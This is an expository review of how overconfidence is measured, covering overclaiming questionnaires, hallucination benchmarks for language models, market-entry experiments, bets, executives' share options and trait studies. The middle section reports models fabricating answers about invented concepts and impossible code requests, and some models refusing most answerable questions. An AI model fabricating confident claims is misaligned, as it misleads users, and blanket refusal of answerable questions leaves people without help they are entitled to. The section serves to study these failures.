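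Memory can produce false claims without any wish to impress. "Cholarine" looks like chlorine, so it may seem familiar to someone who remembers a little chemistry, but a person who has never heard of chlorine has no reason to recognise it. Others may take it for a typing error. Paulhus and colleagues report preliminary evidence that overclaiming scores partly reflect a general memory bias unrelated to narcissism, and they treat this part as noise. When measuring overconfidence, this bias is a bigger problem than random noise, because people who easily find things familiar would consistently score high without having an inflated view of themselves.

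A careless respondent who picks ratings at random claims real items and foils equally often, so her sensitivity is about zero. Her overclaiming score, averaged over the six cutoffs, is also about zero, which is well above the −0.41 of the Canadian students at the lowest cutoff alone. Anyone who ignored her sensitivity would mistake her for a strong overclaimer. A habit of choosing the high end of every scale would have a similar effect, but Paulhus and colleagues found no sign of it in their pilot study. When they reversed the scale for some categories, scores for different categories correlated as strongly as before.

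The evidence that the scores reflect real overconfidence consists mainly of modest correlations. In the Canadian sample, overclaimers rated their own intelligence higher than their IQ scores would predict, with a coefficient of 0.25, and the German correlation with confidence ratings was about the same size. People who overrate themselves on tasks of pure guessing also tend to overclaim. These links are too consistent to dismiss, but we would also expect them if overconfidence were only one of several causes of a high score. An overclaiming test is therefore weak evidence of how much a particular person overrates their abilities.

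### Asking language models about invented things

Researchers give language models a similar test by asking about things that do not exist. Most call a false claim to know about them a hallucination, meaning a statement with no basis in fact or in the model's training data.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For technical terms, they spliced words together and swapped the results into existing phrases, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For named things such as festivals and battles, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. The remaining concepts are therefore unlikely to exist, though some might.

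Jung and Gonen asked each model whether a concept existed or asked about one of its properties, such as its meaning, date or place. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained. On 120 sample replies, it agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Every reply that did not abstain counted as a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of replies that were hallucinations for five of the 21 models.

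| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Named things: does it exist? | Named things: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 48 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 5 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 29 | 29 |

Most of the models tested were small, and newer systems may do better. Jung and Gonen also note that searching the web often helps chatbots abstain, probably because the search finds nothing.

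Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a similar test in *HalluLens*. They mixed the names of real animals, plants and medicines to make new ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checked these against a fixed reference list. They also had language models invent businesses, products and events. Their score is the false acceptance rate, the share of prompts to which a model responds with information about the invented thing. They generate new names for each evaluation, so a developer can't lower the rate by training a model on the old ones.

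### Whether a model's false claim means the same thing

The rating scale in the human questionnaire includes "never heard of it". A model asked "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" is given no such option, and the question implies that the term has a meaning, so a correct reply has to contradict the user. GPT-OSS 20B treated only 4% of the invented terms as real when asked directly whether they were, but gave a meaning for 55% when asked what they meant. Many of its false claims therefore seem to come from accepting the premise of the question.

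Deference to the premise doesn't explain every result in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro made false claims about invented festivals, battles and other named things equally often whether or not the question assumed that they existed. The names themselves may have been convincing. One of them, "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", could probably be the name of a real festival. Jung and Gonen's human raters found the invented names as plausible as those of rare real things, though less specific. A vague or easily interpreted name may lead a model to make a reasonable guess at its meaning, and that guess would count as a hallucination.

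A researcher could test the effect of plausibility by grading foils from obvious to convincing, but this is hard to do well. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) uses invented experts, such as a professor at a non-existent institute in Zurich, and invented agreements and technical terms. It aims to distinguish models that go along with a false claim from those that cannot recognise one, but it acknowledges that its foils have not been calibrated for difficulty. Two models tested with different foils may therefore get different scores even if they are equally prone to accept false claims. The same problem arises when people are asked about "cholarine", but they all answer the same questionnaire.

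Training also shapes how readily a model answers. Jung and Gonen cite earlier work that attributes hallucination partly to training procedures that encourage models to answer when they are uncertain. Their own comparisons fit this account, since related models differ widely. Gemma 3 4B made false claims on 90% of prompts about invented medical terms, compared with 47% for MedGemma 4B, a version adapted for medicine. But specialised training did not always help. For invented legal terms, a version of Mistral 7B adapted for law made false claims on 90% of prompts, compared with 64% for the original.

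Training can change how well a model separates real things from invented ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model that at first gave real things an average probability of 0.946 of being real and invented ones 0.008, a gap of 0.938. Further training on documents that confidently described something non-existent reduced the gap to 0.620, averaged over 25 versions of the model that had each learned one false fact. The model's confidence in real things did not fall, so the average probability it gave invented ones must have risen to about one in three. In signal-detection terms, this training reduced the model's sensitivity, whereas a stronger habit of answering would lower its threshold.

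### What a low rate of false claims shows

A model can avoid false claims by recognising that a concept is unfamiliar, or by refusing to answer many questions of every kind. The false-claim rate can be the same in both cases. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions about invented things, but one answers 95% of questions about real things and the other only 60%. Their sensitivities are 2.93 and 1.53, so the first is much better at telling real things from invented ones. It also has a lower threshold for answering ($c$ = −0.18, compared with +0.51 for the second).

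Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts, to check whether models were abstaining regardless of whether a concept exists. Many models abstained mainly on the invented ones. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which made the fewest false claims, also tended to abstain more than the others on real concepts. Some of their apparent caution may therefore be a general tendency to decline.

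Results on real questions give further reason to doubt that low rates of false claims show that a model knows its limits. Llama 3.1 8B made false claims on only 7.3% of prompts in the full PhantomBench test, but it refused 83% of the answerable Wikipedia questions that Bang and colleagues gave it. Qwen 2.5 7B made false claims on 9.1% of PhantomBench prompts but refused only 14% of the Wikipedia questions, and 85% of the answers it gave were wrong or impossible to verify. If answering counts as a sign of confidence, Qwen seems badly overconfident about real facts despite its apparent caution about invented terms.

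Scoring abstention as a success can also miss errors. A reply that treats an invented event as real but gives no date for it counts as abstaining, so a model can have a low rate on questions about dates and places while still accepting false premises. Abstaining replies can also contain other errors. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 and found false or invented information in 17% of them.

### Comparisons across models

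Whether these rates reflect a lasting tendency depends on how they relate to other measures across models. Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.755), and less with abstention on common ones (0.322). This supports using invented concepts to study how models handle obscure subjects. It is weaker evidence about differences between models than the 64 data points suggest, because these came from only eight models, each tested with four kinds of question on two sets of concepts. If models answer questions about meaning more often than questions about dates, whatever the concept, that alone will raise the correlation. Both quantities are also abstention rates, so the result does not show whether models that make more false claims are worse calibrated.

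Larger models in a family usually answer more factual questions correctly, so size is a rough measure of ability. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of false claims about what invented terms mean fell from 23% for the smallest model to 8% for the 14B model, then rose to 14% for the 32B model. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 26% for the 8B model to 51% for the 70B model. Greater ability evidently doesn't ensure fewer false claims, though two families are too few to estimate a correlation.

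*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models with programming requests that no program could satisfy, rather than with invented names. The models fabricated code for 54% of these requests, with rates from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. They wrongly refused a solvable request only once in 1,547 responses, so excessive caution was not a factor. Models that fabricated more on the impossible requests also fabricated more on the solvable ones, with a correlation of 0.64. The paper's interpretation is that models have a general disposition to fabricate. But models that are worse at programming are likely to invent non-existent functions in both cases, so the correlation could equally reflect ability. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare models of similar programming skill, or show that the models that fabricate most are also overconfident on a test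 that measures confidence separately.

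## What people's choices reveal: market entry, bets and executives' share options

A person who claims to know about cholarine, or who says she is 90% sure of a wrong answer, usually loses nothing by it. Economists therefore tend to distrust such statements and prefer to infer confidence from choices that lose people money when their beliefs are wrong. They also prefer to study choices because overconfidence in business does most harm when someone acts on it, for example by overpaying for a rival company.

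People's choices depend on what they want as well as what they believe. Suppose a quiz-taker can either keep £5 or receive £10 if her answer is right. If she keeps the £5, she may think she is probably wrong, or she may be fairly sure she is right but dislike gambling. A risk-neutral person cares only about average winnings, while a risk-averse person would give up part of that average for certainty. Her choice alone can't show whether she is underconfident or risk-averse.

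### A market with room for only a few

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, studied whether people start too many businesses because they overrate their own abilities. In each round of their experiment, a group of students decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with a known capacity. If the capacity was $c$, the top $c$ entrants shared $50, with more for the higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. With a capacity of four, for example, the prizes were $20, $15, $10 and $5. People who stayed out neither won nor lost. If $E$ people entered, and $E$ was at least $c$, the entrants' total profit was

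$$50 - 10\,(E - c)$$

The entrants' combined profit is zero when five more people enter than the market has room for. With a capacity of four, nine entrants break even as a group, and a tenth makes the average entrant lose money. A risk-neutral person who thinks her chances are average should therefore stay out if she expects nine others to enter.

In one condition, a random draw ranked the entrants. In the other, their rank depended on a quiz or puzzles that they completed only after making all their entry decisions. More students entered when rank depended on skill, and total profits were lower. The effect was largest among students who had volunteered knowing that skill at trivia would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason, an error that Camerer and Lovallo call reference group neglect.

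The students also predicted fairly accurately how many people would enter, so they had not simply underestimated the competition. Many entered markets in which they expected the average entrant to lose money, which makes sense if they thought they would rank above the average entrant. Camerer and Lovallo therefore attribute the extra entry to overplacement. A taste for risk doesn't explain the result, because the same people faced the same prizes in both conditions.

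The comparison works only if people feel the same about risks that depend on skill as about risks that depend on luck. Grieco and Hogarth argue that they don't, because people like uncertain bets when the uncertainty concerns their own competence. They conclude from their experiment that overconfidence plays no role in excess entry. If they are right, a student might enter the skill market while believing her chances are only average, because she would rather bet on herself than on a random draw.

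In later entry games, too many people entered markets where the task was easy instead of markets where it was hard. Overplacement would produce this pattern, because it rises as tasks get easier. But people also feel more competent at easy tasks, so the pattern doesn't rule out Grieco and Hogarth's explanation. Either way, a researcher can change the amount of excess entry by changing the quiz, just as they can change the difference score.

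Even if overplacement explains the extra entry, the number of times a person enters doesn't measure her overconfidence, because a student who is excellent at trivia may be right to enter every time. The evidence for overplacement comes from the whole group, since its members cannot all rank near the top.

### Separating confidence from attitudes to risk

In *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2014) tested how far attitudes to risk distort a measure based on bets. At the University of Nottingham, 86 people answered questions about which of two cities had the larger population. After each answer, 46 of them completed the sentence "I am ___% confident that my answer is correct". The other 40 filled in a table of 20 choices between £10 if their answer was right and a guaranteed sum, which fell from £10 in the top row to 50p in the bottom row. A risk-neutral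 person who is 67% sure of her answer values the bet at £6.70, so she should switch to it when the guaranteed sum drops to £6.50.

Before the quiz, everyone had filled in 25 similar tables about lotteries with known odds, such as a 50% chance of £10. Since the odds were stated, these choices could show each person's attitude to risk without involving her confidence in her own knowledge. Murad and colleagues used them to estimate three numbers for each person. If she is sure of an answer with probability $p$, the model values her £10 bet at

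$$10\,w(p)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{\beta p^{\gamma}}{\beta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much she values extra money. If it is below 1, each additional pound matters less to her than the last. The function $w$ describes how much weight she gives a probability when deciding. When $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all 1, the bet is worth £10 times her confidence.

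Suppose a perfectly calibrated participant is 70% sure of each answer. If $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, her bet is worth £5.50 to her. A researcher who assumed she was risk-neutral would conclude she was 55% confident, and therefore underconfident by 15 points. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 instead of 1, the bet is worth about £4.74, and the same researcher would conclude she thought her answer was probably wrong.

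Real participants gave similarly implausible results. Nearly half of those who filled in the betting tables appeared to be less than 50% confident on average, although they could have got 50% of the answers right by guessing. Murad and colleagues then used the lottery choices to adjust for each person's attitude to risk.

| Measure of confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | −2.7 points |
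| Bets, assuming risk neutrality | −21.2 points |
| Bets, adjusted for risk attitude | −8.6 points |

The adjustment removed about 60% of the apparent underconfidence, but the rest was still statistically significant. The average for stated percentages is small because of a hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence of 7.0 points on the harder questions offsets underconfidence of 11.5 points on the easier ones. Stated percentages and adjusted bets had similar absolute errors, at 10 to 12 points per question.

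Some of the remaining underconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Murad and colleagues excluded four questions that fewer than 40% of participants answered correctly, because people could not report confidence below 50%. Any permitted confidence report on those questions would have added to the measured overconfidence, so excluding the questions lowered the averages. The adjustment also assumes that people treat their confidence in an answer like the stated odds of a lottery. If Grieco and Hogarth are right that people enjoy betting on their own competence, this assumption is wrong.

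Removing everything related to risk attitude may also remove some of the confidence that a researcher wants to measure. Among the people who simply stated a percentage, those more willing to take risks in the lotteries reported higher confidence. Their statements involved no bet, so the payment method can't explain this link. Optimism, for example, might make people both more confident and more willing to gamble.

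A different kind of bet can avoid much of the problem. The researcher offers the same £10 prize in both options, so that the participant wins it either if her answer is right or with a stated probability $q$. If her confidence is $p$, she prefers to bet on her answer when

$$p\,U(10) + (1-p)\,U(0) > q\,U(10) + (1-q)\,U(0)$$

where $U$ is how much she values each sum. As long as she prefers £10 to nothing, this reduces to $p > q$. How much she values the money no longer matters, though a liking for bets on her own competence still does.

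Murad and colleagues describe two earlier experiments of this kind. Urbig, Stauf and Weitzel found that, on average, confidence inferred this way was extremely close to actual success. In an experiment by Blavatskyy, most participants preferred a lottery whose odds matched their own success rate, which he interpreted as underconfidence. But both experiments concerned performance over ten questions, and people tend to be less overconfident about a set of questions than about single answers. The ten-question format may therefore explain the absence of overconfidence as much as the payments do.

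### Executives who hold on to their options

Researchers can seldom give chief executives a quiz, so they often use financial records instead. A share option gives an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. If that price is $10 and the shares trade at $14, the option is 40% "in the money". Executives generally cannot sell these options, and their pay and reputation already depend on the company. A risk-averse executive would therefore normally use a valuable option well before it expires and invest the proceeds elsewhere.

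Malmendier and Tate (2015) say that overconfidence in chief executives is most often measured from their decisions about their own share options. Their "Longholder" rule classifies a chief executive as overconfident if she still holds an option when its final year begins and it is at least 40% in the money at that point. A looser rule, "Holder67", applies if she keeps an option she could exercise that is at least 67% in the money, however long it has left. They had earlier found that companies run by Longholders tied their investment more closely to available cash and were more likely to make mergers that destroyed value.

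An executive might also keep her options because she knows something good about the company that investors don't. In that case she should profit from waiting, but Malmendier and Tate found no evidence that such executives did better than they would have by investing in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. This counts against inside information as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule out a high tolerance for risk, because someone comfortable with risk may hold on without expecting unusual returns.

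An executive may also hold her options to postpone tax, or because the board forbids her to exercise them. She may have reduced her exposure through other financial contracts, which would not appear in the option records. Keeping her own money at stake may also persuade employees and suppliers to commit to the company, and she could hold the options for that reason even with an accurate view of its prospects.

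### Whether the executive measures agree

Hill, Kern and White (2014), in *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?*, calculated seven published measures for the chief executives of 94 large American companies. Only six of the 21 correlations between these measures were statistically significant, and the average of all 21 was about 0.14. The value of the options executives had kept correlated with the other measures as follows.

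| Other measure | Correlation with options kept |
|---|---|
| Recent return on the company's shares | 0.55 |
| Favourable press coverage | 0.51 |
| Company investment | 0.23 |
| Executive's purchases of company shares | −0.04 |
| Personal statements in letters to shareholders | −0.07 |
| Pay relative to the next highest-paid executive | −0.14 |

The near-zero correlation with share purchases is the most damaging, because researchers read both behaviours as a sign that the executive expects the shares to rise. With 94 companies, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.24 and 0.16. Unreliable measures could also make a stronger relation look weaker, as with the quiz scores, but that unreliability would itself be a weakness.

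All six significant correlations are among options, share returns, press coverage and investment, and business success could explain them even if the executives were not overconfident. When a company's shares rise, its executive's options become more valuable and journalists write more favourably about her. The result is less conclusive for the Longholder rule, because Hill and colleagues used the total value of unexercised options, whether or not they were close to expiry.

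They also gave 45 scholars short descriptions of the measures and asked whether each best reflected executive overconfidence or something else. Two of the three groups were asked about hubris or self-confidence instead. Share purchases did best, but only 53% chose the intended category, well below the usual threshold of 80%. The description of option-holding did not mention that the executive had waited until the final year, which may have made it less convincing. The disagreement extends beyond these seven measures. *Executive Confidence*, a review of 118 studies of executives, says that the number of competing definitions and measures makes past research harder to understand.

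*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) compared the option rules with a structured assessment. The consulting firm ghSMART had interviewed candidates for senior jobs for about four hours each and rated them on a fixed list of characteristics. Of the candidates who became chief executives of public companies, 67 had usable records. Nine of these were Longholders and 25 met the looser Holder67 rule, so who counts as overconfident depends heavily on the rule.

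Longholders had received lower ratings for listening and openness to criticism, and earlier research associates low ratings on these traits with overconfidence. But they also scored lower for acting quickly and staying calm under pressure, which Kaplan and colleagues expected to be higher in overconfident people. Longholders had the lower average on 27 of the 28 characteristics analysed, which looks more like a generally weaker assessment than a distinctive profile of overconfidence.

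A summary score for general ability averaged −0.23 for Longholders and 0.52 for the others, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.32 between ability and being a Longholder. Less able executives may be more overconfident, or they may be worse at working out when to use their options. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar link for executives whose companies forecast higher earnings than they achieved, but that measure has the same problem as the difference score, because it also rises when an executive performs badly.

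Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the Longholder rule captures a distinct aspect of overconfidence, because it still predicted how closely investment followed cash after they controlled for ability and other characteristics. This evidence is tentative because the study had only nine Longholders. The remaining effect could also come from risk tolerance or anything else the interviews did not measure. ghSMART did not rate overconfidence, so the study could not check the Longholder rule against a direct assessment.

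### When a choice can count as confidence

A choice-based measure needs an independent measure of what the person believes, which surveys can provide for executives. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked chief financial officers every quarter for their forecasts of the S&P 500, then compared the forecasts with the index's later value to see whether they were too precise. If a researcher collected similar forecasts from chief executives about their own companies, she could test whether those who keep their options longest also overestimate how well their companies will do. She would need to compare executives with similar attitudes to risk and similar freedom to sell.

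The independent measure must also be sound. According to *Development of the overconfidence measurement instrument for the economic experiment* (Michailova, 2010), economists had often relied on too few questions, or on tests that mixed hard and easy ones unevenly. Michailova's test has six easy, six medium and six hard questions, so that difficulty alone is less likely to make a whole group look overconfident.

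Researchers also need to compare a choice with the person's actual chances, not just with the outcome, because a well-judged bet can still lose. In a laboratory, they can offer the same person dozens of bets and compare her choices with her success rate, and they can do the same with language models. An executive may make only a few important decisions about options in her career, and the company's share price depends on much that she does not control. Option records are therefore better suited to comparing groups of executives than to judging whether a particular executive is overconfident.

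## Tasks on which people can only guess, and whether overconfidence is a trait

People may differ in how well they think they did on a test because they differ in ability. Researchers can largely rule this out by setting a task so hard that everyone is more or less guessing. Someone who keeps believing she did well on such tasks has no skill that would justify her belief. These tasks can also help show whether overconfidence is a lasting trait, because researchers can use them to check whether the same people are overconfident about quite different things.

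### Ten blurred images

*Individual Differences in Overconfidence* (Binnendyk and Pennycook, 2024) introduced the best-known task of this kind, the Generalized Overconfidence Task. Participants see ten "adversarial" images, which are made to fool image-recognition software, for a fraction of a second each. After each image, they choose between two labels, such as "chimpanzee" and "baseball player". They then read that random guessing would give about 5 correct answers out of 10, and estimate how many they got right beyond those 5, from 0 to 5. An answer of 2 means that they think they got 7 right.

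In the first study, 302 people scored 5.93 on average and estimated 6.79, so they overestimated by 0.86. Their estimates correlated −0.17 with their scores, so people who gave higher estimates tended to score slightly lower. In a second study of 499 people, the average score was 5.92 and the correlation was −0.02. In later sessions, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.06, so people had no useful idea of how they had done.

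An average of 5.9 shows that the images were not completely unreadable. But people don't seem to have differed in how well they could read them. If everyone had a 59.3% chance of getting each image right, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10 \times 0.593 \times 0.407} \approx 1.55$$

The figures from the first study imply a standard deviation of about 1.54, so luck could account for all the variation in the scores.

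The usual difference score (estimated score minus actual score) works badly here because the actual score mostly reflects luck. If two people made the same estimate, but one happened to guess 8 images correctly and the other 5, the first would look three points less overconfident. In the first study, the difference score must have correlated about −0.74 with the number of correct answers, although that number hardly reflected skill. Binnendyk and Pennycook therefore prefer the estimate alone.

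### Whether a high estimate is overconfidence

If everyone really has the same chance of success, people's estimates of their scores rank them by overconfidence as well as by confidence. Measuring overconfidence requires comparing each estimate with the truth, but here that means subtracting the same expected score from every estimate, which leaves the order unchanged. With an expected score of 5.93, someone who estimates 9 is overconfident by about 3 points, and someone who estimates 7 by about 1.

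But the ranking doesn't show where overconfidence begins. Someone who estimates 6 is about right, and someone who estimates 5 is slightly too modest, even though a pure guesser would score 5. A researcher who assumed everyone was guessing would wrongly count the first person as overconfident and the second as well calibrated.

The answer to the objection also assumes that people's numbers express what they believe about their scores. The response scale, which runs from 0 to 5, makes this doubtful. Someone who picks a number at random will pick 2.5 on average, which is higher than the 1.79 of the first sample, and so will tend to look overconfident. Someone who dislikes the ends of scales and usually picks 2 or 3 will too.

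Binnendyk and Pennycook acknowledge a version of this problem. Some people may avoid extreme estimates more than others, which could produce different scores on the task without any general overconfidence. They suggest also testing people on an easier set of images. If everyone scored about 9 out of 10, a person who avoids extremes would tend to underestimate her score, whereas someone with an inflated view of her abilities should not.

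### How the wording changes the result

In an earlier version of the task, people reported how many images they had identified correctly. Most answered zero, although someone who guesses between two labels ten times will get about five right. They probably meant that they had recognised none of the images, not that all ten answers were wrong. The newer question is about performance above chance, to remove this ambiguity.

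Li, Hale and Moore (2024), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, gave the blurred images to 138 people, whose average estimate was 2.36 and average score was 5.57. Li and colleagues treat 2.36 as an estimate of the full score, so they report that people underestimated themselves by 3.21 points. Under the newer wording, 2.36 would mean 7.36 out of 10, and people would have overestimated themselves by 1.79 points.

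The first reading, that people gave a plain count, is more plausible because the same people estimated an average of 3.94 for the other participants. If that meant 3.94 above chance, they would have expected others to score almost 9 out of 10 on nearly illegible pictures. But if they gave a plain count, many of them must have estimated scores well below what guessing would produce. It is then unclear whether they were reporting the scores they expected or the number of images they thought they had recognised.

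The scale was clear in another of their samples. After seeing the images, 242 people answered a practice question about the most likely score for someone who guesses, and learned that it was 5 out of 10. They then estimated their own scores out of 10. The average estimate was 4.39 and the average score was 6.53, so they underestimated their scores by an average of 2.14 points.

The same task has therefore produced average overestimation of nearly one point and average underestimation of more than two. The samples differed in other ways, but the question probably caused the difference, since one scale excludes all estimates below 5 and the other allows them. The task can't show whether people in general are overconfident. At best, it can rank people who answered the same question by how confident they are.

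### Stable estimates of unstable scores

Binnendyk and Pennycook tested whether these differences between people last. In each of two studies, about 250 people completed the image task and two ordinary tests, the Cognitive Reflection Test and a numeracy test, then repeated all three after 15 days with different questions and images. The Cognitive Reflection Test asks questions that invite an intuitive but wrong answer. For example, many people say that a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now first, but the runner is now second. The table gives the correlations between the two sessions, with the first study before the second.

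| Score | Blurred images | Cognitive Reflection Test | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.42, 0.35 |
| Estimated score | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.58, 0.40 | 0.65, 0.63 |
| Estimated minus actual score | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.37, 0.18 |
| Average confidence in single answers (second study only) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

On the blurred images, people's estimates were fairly stable even though their scores were not. This is the strongest result for the task, because lasting differences in skill can explain stable confidence on the other two tests but not on this one. Confidence in single answers, which people gave on a slider from 0 to 100, was even more stable. Its stability was 0.77, which is in the normal range for established questionnaires, probably in part because this measure averages several answers.

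It is less clear what the stable part consists of. In the second study, people also estimated how well other participants had done. These estimates correlated at 0.51 over the 15 days, about as strongly as people's estimates of their own scores. Overplacement correlated at only 0.11, partly because it also subtracts the actual score, which depends a good deal on luck. But if people consistently give high estimates for others as well as for themselves, some of the stability must come from something other than a belief that they are better than others. They may think the images are easy for everybody, or they may favour high numbers.

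### What goes with a high estimate

The estimates also correlated with beliefs and judgements unrelated to recognising pictures. The first study measured belief in 12 conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were staged. It also asked people to rate how profound randomly generated sentences seemed, to sort true news headlines from false ones, and to complete an overclaiming test. The last two columns of the table give the corresponding results for difference scores on the two ordinary tests.

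| Outcome | Estimate on blurred images | Cognitive Reflection Test | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Finding random sentences profound | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Overclaiming score | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| False claims to know invented items | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy in judging headlines | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Intellectual humility (questionnaire) | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

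A single question about ten meaningless-looking pictures predicted several of these outcomes better than overconfidence on either of the ordinary tests did. Binnendyk and Pennycook calculated the overclaiming score by subtracting the rate of false claims from the rate of correct ones and reversing the sign. Despite its name, the score therefore measures how badly a person tells real items from invented ones, which depends partly on knowledge. The rate of false claims alone correlated only 0.18 with the estimate.

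A habit of choosing high numbers could produce all the larger correlations in the table. Someone with this habit would give a high estimate, rate the conspiracy theories as probably true and call the random sentences profound. She would also rate false headlines as accurate, which would lower her score for judging them. Carelessness alone is a less likely explanation. In the combined data from 1,291 people, high estimates were not significantly related to failing attention checks, although people who failed an initial check had already been removed. The attention checks don't rule out a habit of choosing high numbers, because attentive people can have it too.

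Past success on tests does not seem to be the main reason for people's high estimates. It could make a high estimate a sensible guess, even if a wrong one, because the images give people little evidence that they will do worse than usual. But if it were the main reason, we would expect people with high estimates to be more educated and better at telling true headlines from false ones. Instead, they tended to be less educated, and they were worse at judging the headlines.

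Agreement with other measures of overconfidence was weak. The estimate correlated 0.25 with overestimation on the numeracy test and 0.18 with overestimation on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and overestimation on those two tests correlated 0.32. Correcting for unreliability raises the first two figures to 0.34 and 0.22, but the published correction treats the one-question estimate as perfectly reliable. Using the 15-day correlations from the first retest study as the reliabilities would raise them to about 0.56 and 0.38, though these values are rough because the retests used shorter versions of the tests. The corrected figures suggest that the measures overlap more than the raw correlations indicate, but even at a correlation of 0.56 they would share only about a third of their variance.

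The estimate correlated only weakly with questionnaire scores, at 0.26 for dogmatism and closed-minded thinking, 0.16 for narcissism, 0.16 for belief in one's general competence, and 0.08 for optimism. Binnendyk and Pennycook take the low figures as evidence that the task measures something distinct, which is fair for optimism. But someone with a generally inflated view of her abilities should also score high on a questionnaire about her general competence, so a correlation of 0.16 there is disappointing evidence of convergent validity.

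### The argument for a common core

In a separate paper whose title also begins *Individual Differences in Overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) make the broadest case that overconfidence is a trait. They accept that single measures of overconfidence tend to correlate only modestly with each other, but argue that researchers have given up too early. A single question on a personality questionnaire is also a poor measure of personality, so psychologists combine many questions before judging whether a trait exists.

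Combining measures helps because whatever they have in common adds up while their separate errors partly cancel out. If $k$ tasks correlate with one another by $\bar{r}$ on average, a person's average across them has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

If the average correlation between tasks is 0.12, a combined score from three tasks has a reliability of about 0.29, and one from twenty tasks has a reliability of about 0.73. A weak correlation between any two tasks could therefore still reflect a real common tendency, but a researcher would need many tasks to measure it in one person.

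Lawson and colleagues analysed their measures together and found a "core overconfidence" that was common to overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, and stable over both short and long periods. Binnendyk and Pennycook report that in an earlier version of this work, correlations among the three forms ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 on questions about geography, history, literature and science. When overestimation and overplacement are measured with the same test, as in Moore and Healy's quizzes, some of the correlation between them results from using the same test.

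General ability can also create a common core. With $C$ for a person's estimated score and $A$ for her actual score, the covariance between overestimation on two tests is

$$\text{cov}(C_1 - A_1,\ C_2 - A_2) = \text{cov}(C_1, C_2) + \text{cov}(A_1, A_2) - \text{cov}(C_1, A_2) - \text{cov}(A_1, C_2)$$

Suppose everybody estimates a score of 6 on both a history quiz and a science quiz. Because the estimates don't vary, people differ in overestimation only because their actual scores differ. If the scores on the two quizzes correlate 0.5, overestimation will also correlate 0.5. A researcher would find a consistent tendency to overestimate, even though everyone had the same confidence and differed only in general knowledge.

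Lawson and colleagues addressed this problem with further studies designed to minimise the correlation between people's accuracy on different tasks, and they still found consistent individual differences. This is strong evidence against the idea that core overconfidence is only general ability. But they also found that traits associated with core overconfidence, such as narcissism and open-minded thinking, are generally related either to confidence or to accuracy. A high core score may therefore come from high confidence in one person and from low accuracy in another.

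The evidence for a general tendency to be confident is older and less disputed. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* summarises numerous studies which found that people who are more confident on one kind of task are more confident on others, including general knowledge, logical reasoning and judgements about what they see. This tendency is related to cognitive ability but distinct from it. Whether overconfidence is also a trait depends on whether the consistency across tasks remains when a researcher compares people's confidence with their actual performance.

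### The argument from varied tasks and occasions

Li and colleagues made that comparison across deliberately different tasks. Of 402 baseball fans who passed a screening quiz, 381 gave usable answers. They predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual pattern-completion puzzles, and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess within 10 pounds of the true weight counted as correct. The researchers chose sport to improve the chances of finding a trait, because people in a preliminary survey had thought consistent overconfidence was most likely to appear in sports forecasts.

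After each task, participants estimated their own score and the average score of everyone in the study. They also used sliders to estimate the percentage of participants who got each possible score from 0 to 10. Ten months later, 138 of them provided usable data again. A separate group of 135 football fans predicted ten games on each of two occasions a week apart. The table gives the average correlations between different tasks, then the correlations between the two sets of football predictions.

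| Form of overconfidence | Between tasks, first occasion | Between tasks, ten months later | Football predictions, one week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The correlations behind these averages vary. Overestimation on the puzzles correlated 0.22 with overestimation on the baseball forecasts, but −0.01 with overestimation on the weight guesses. Over the ten months, the nine scores (three forms on three tasks) had test-retest correlations between 0.17 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 and 0.71 for questionnaires on narcissism and open-minded thinking in the same study. Li and colleagues conclude that overestimation and overplacement are too inconsistent to count as stable traits.

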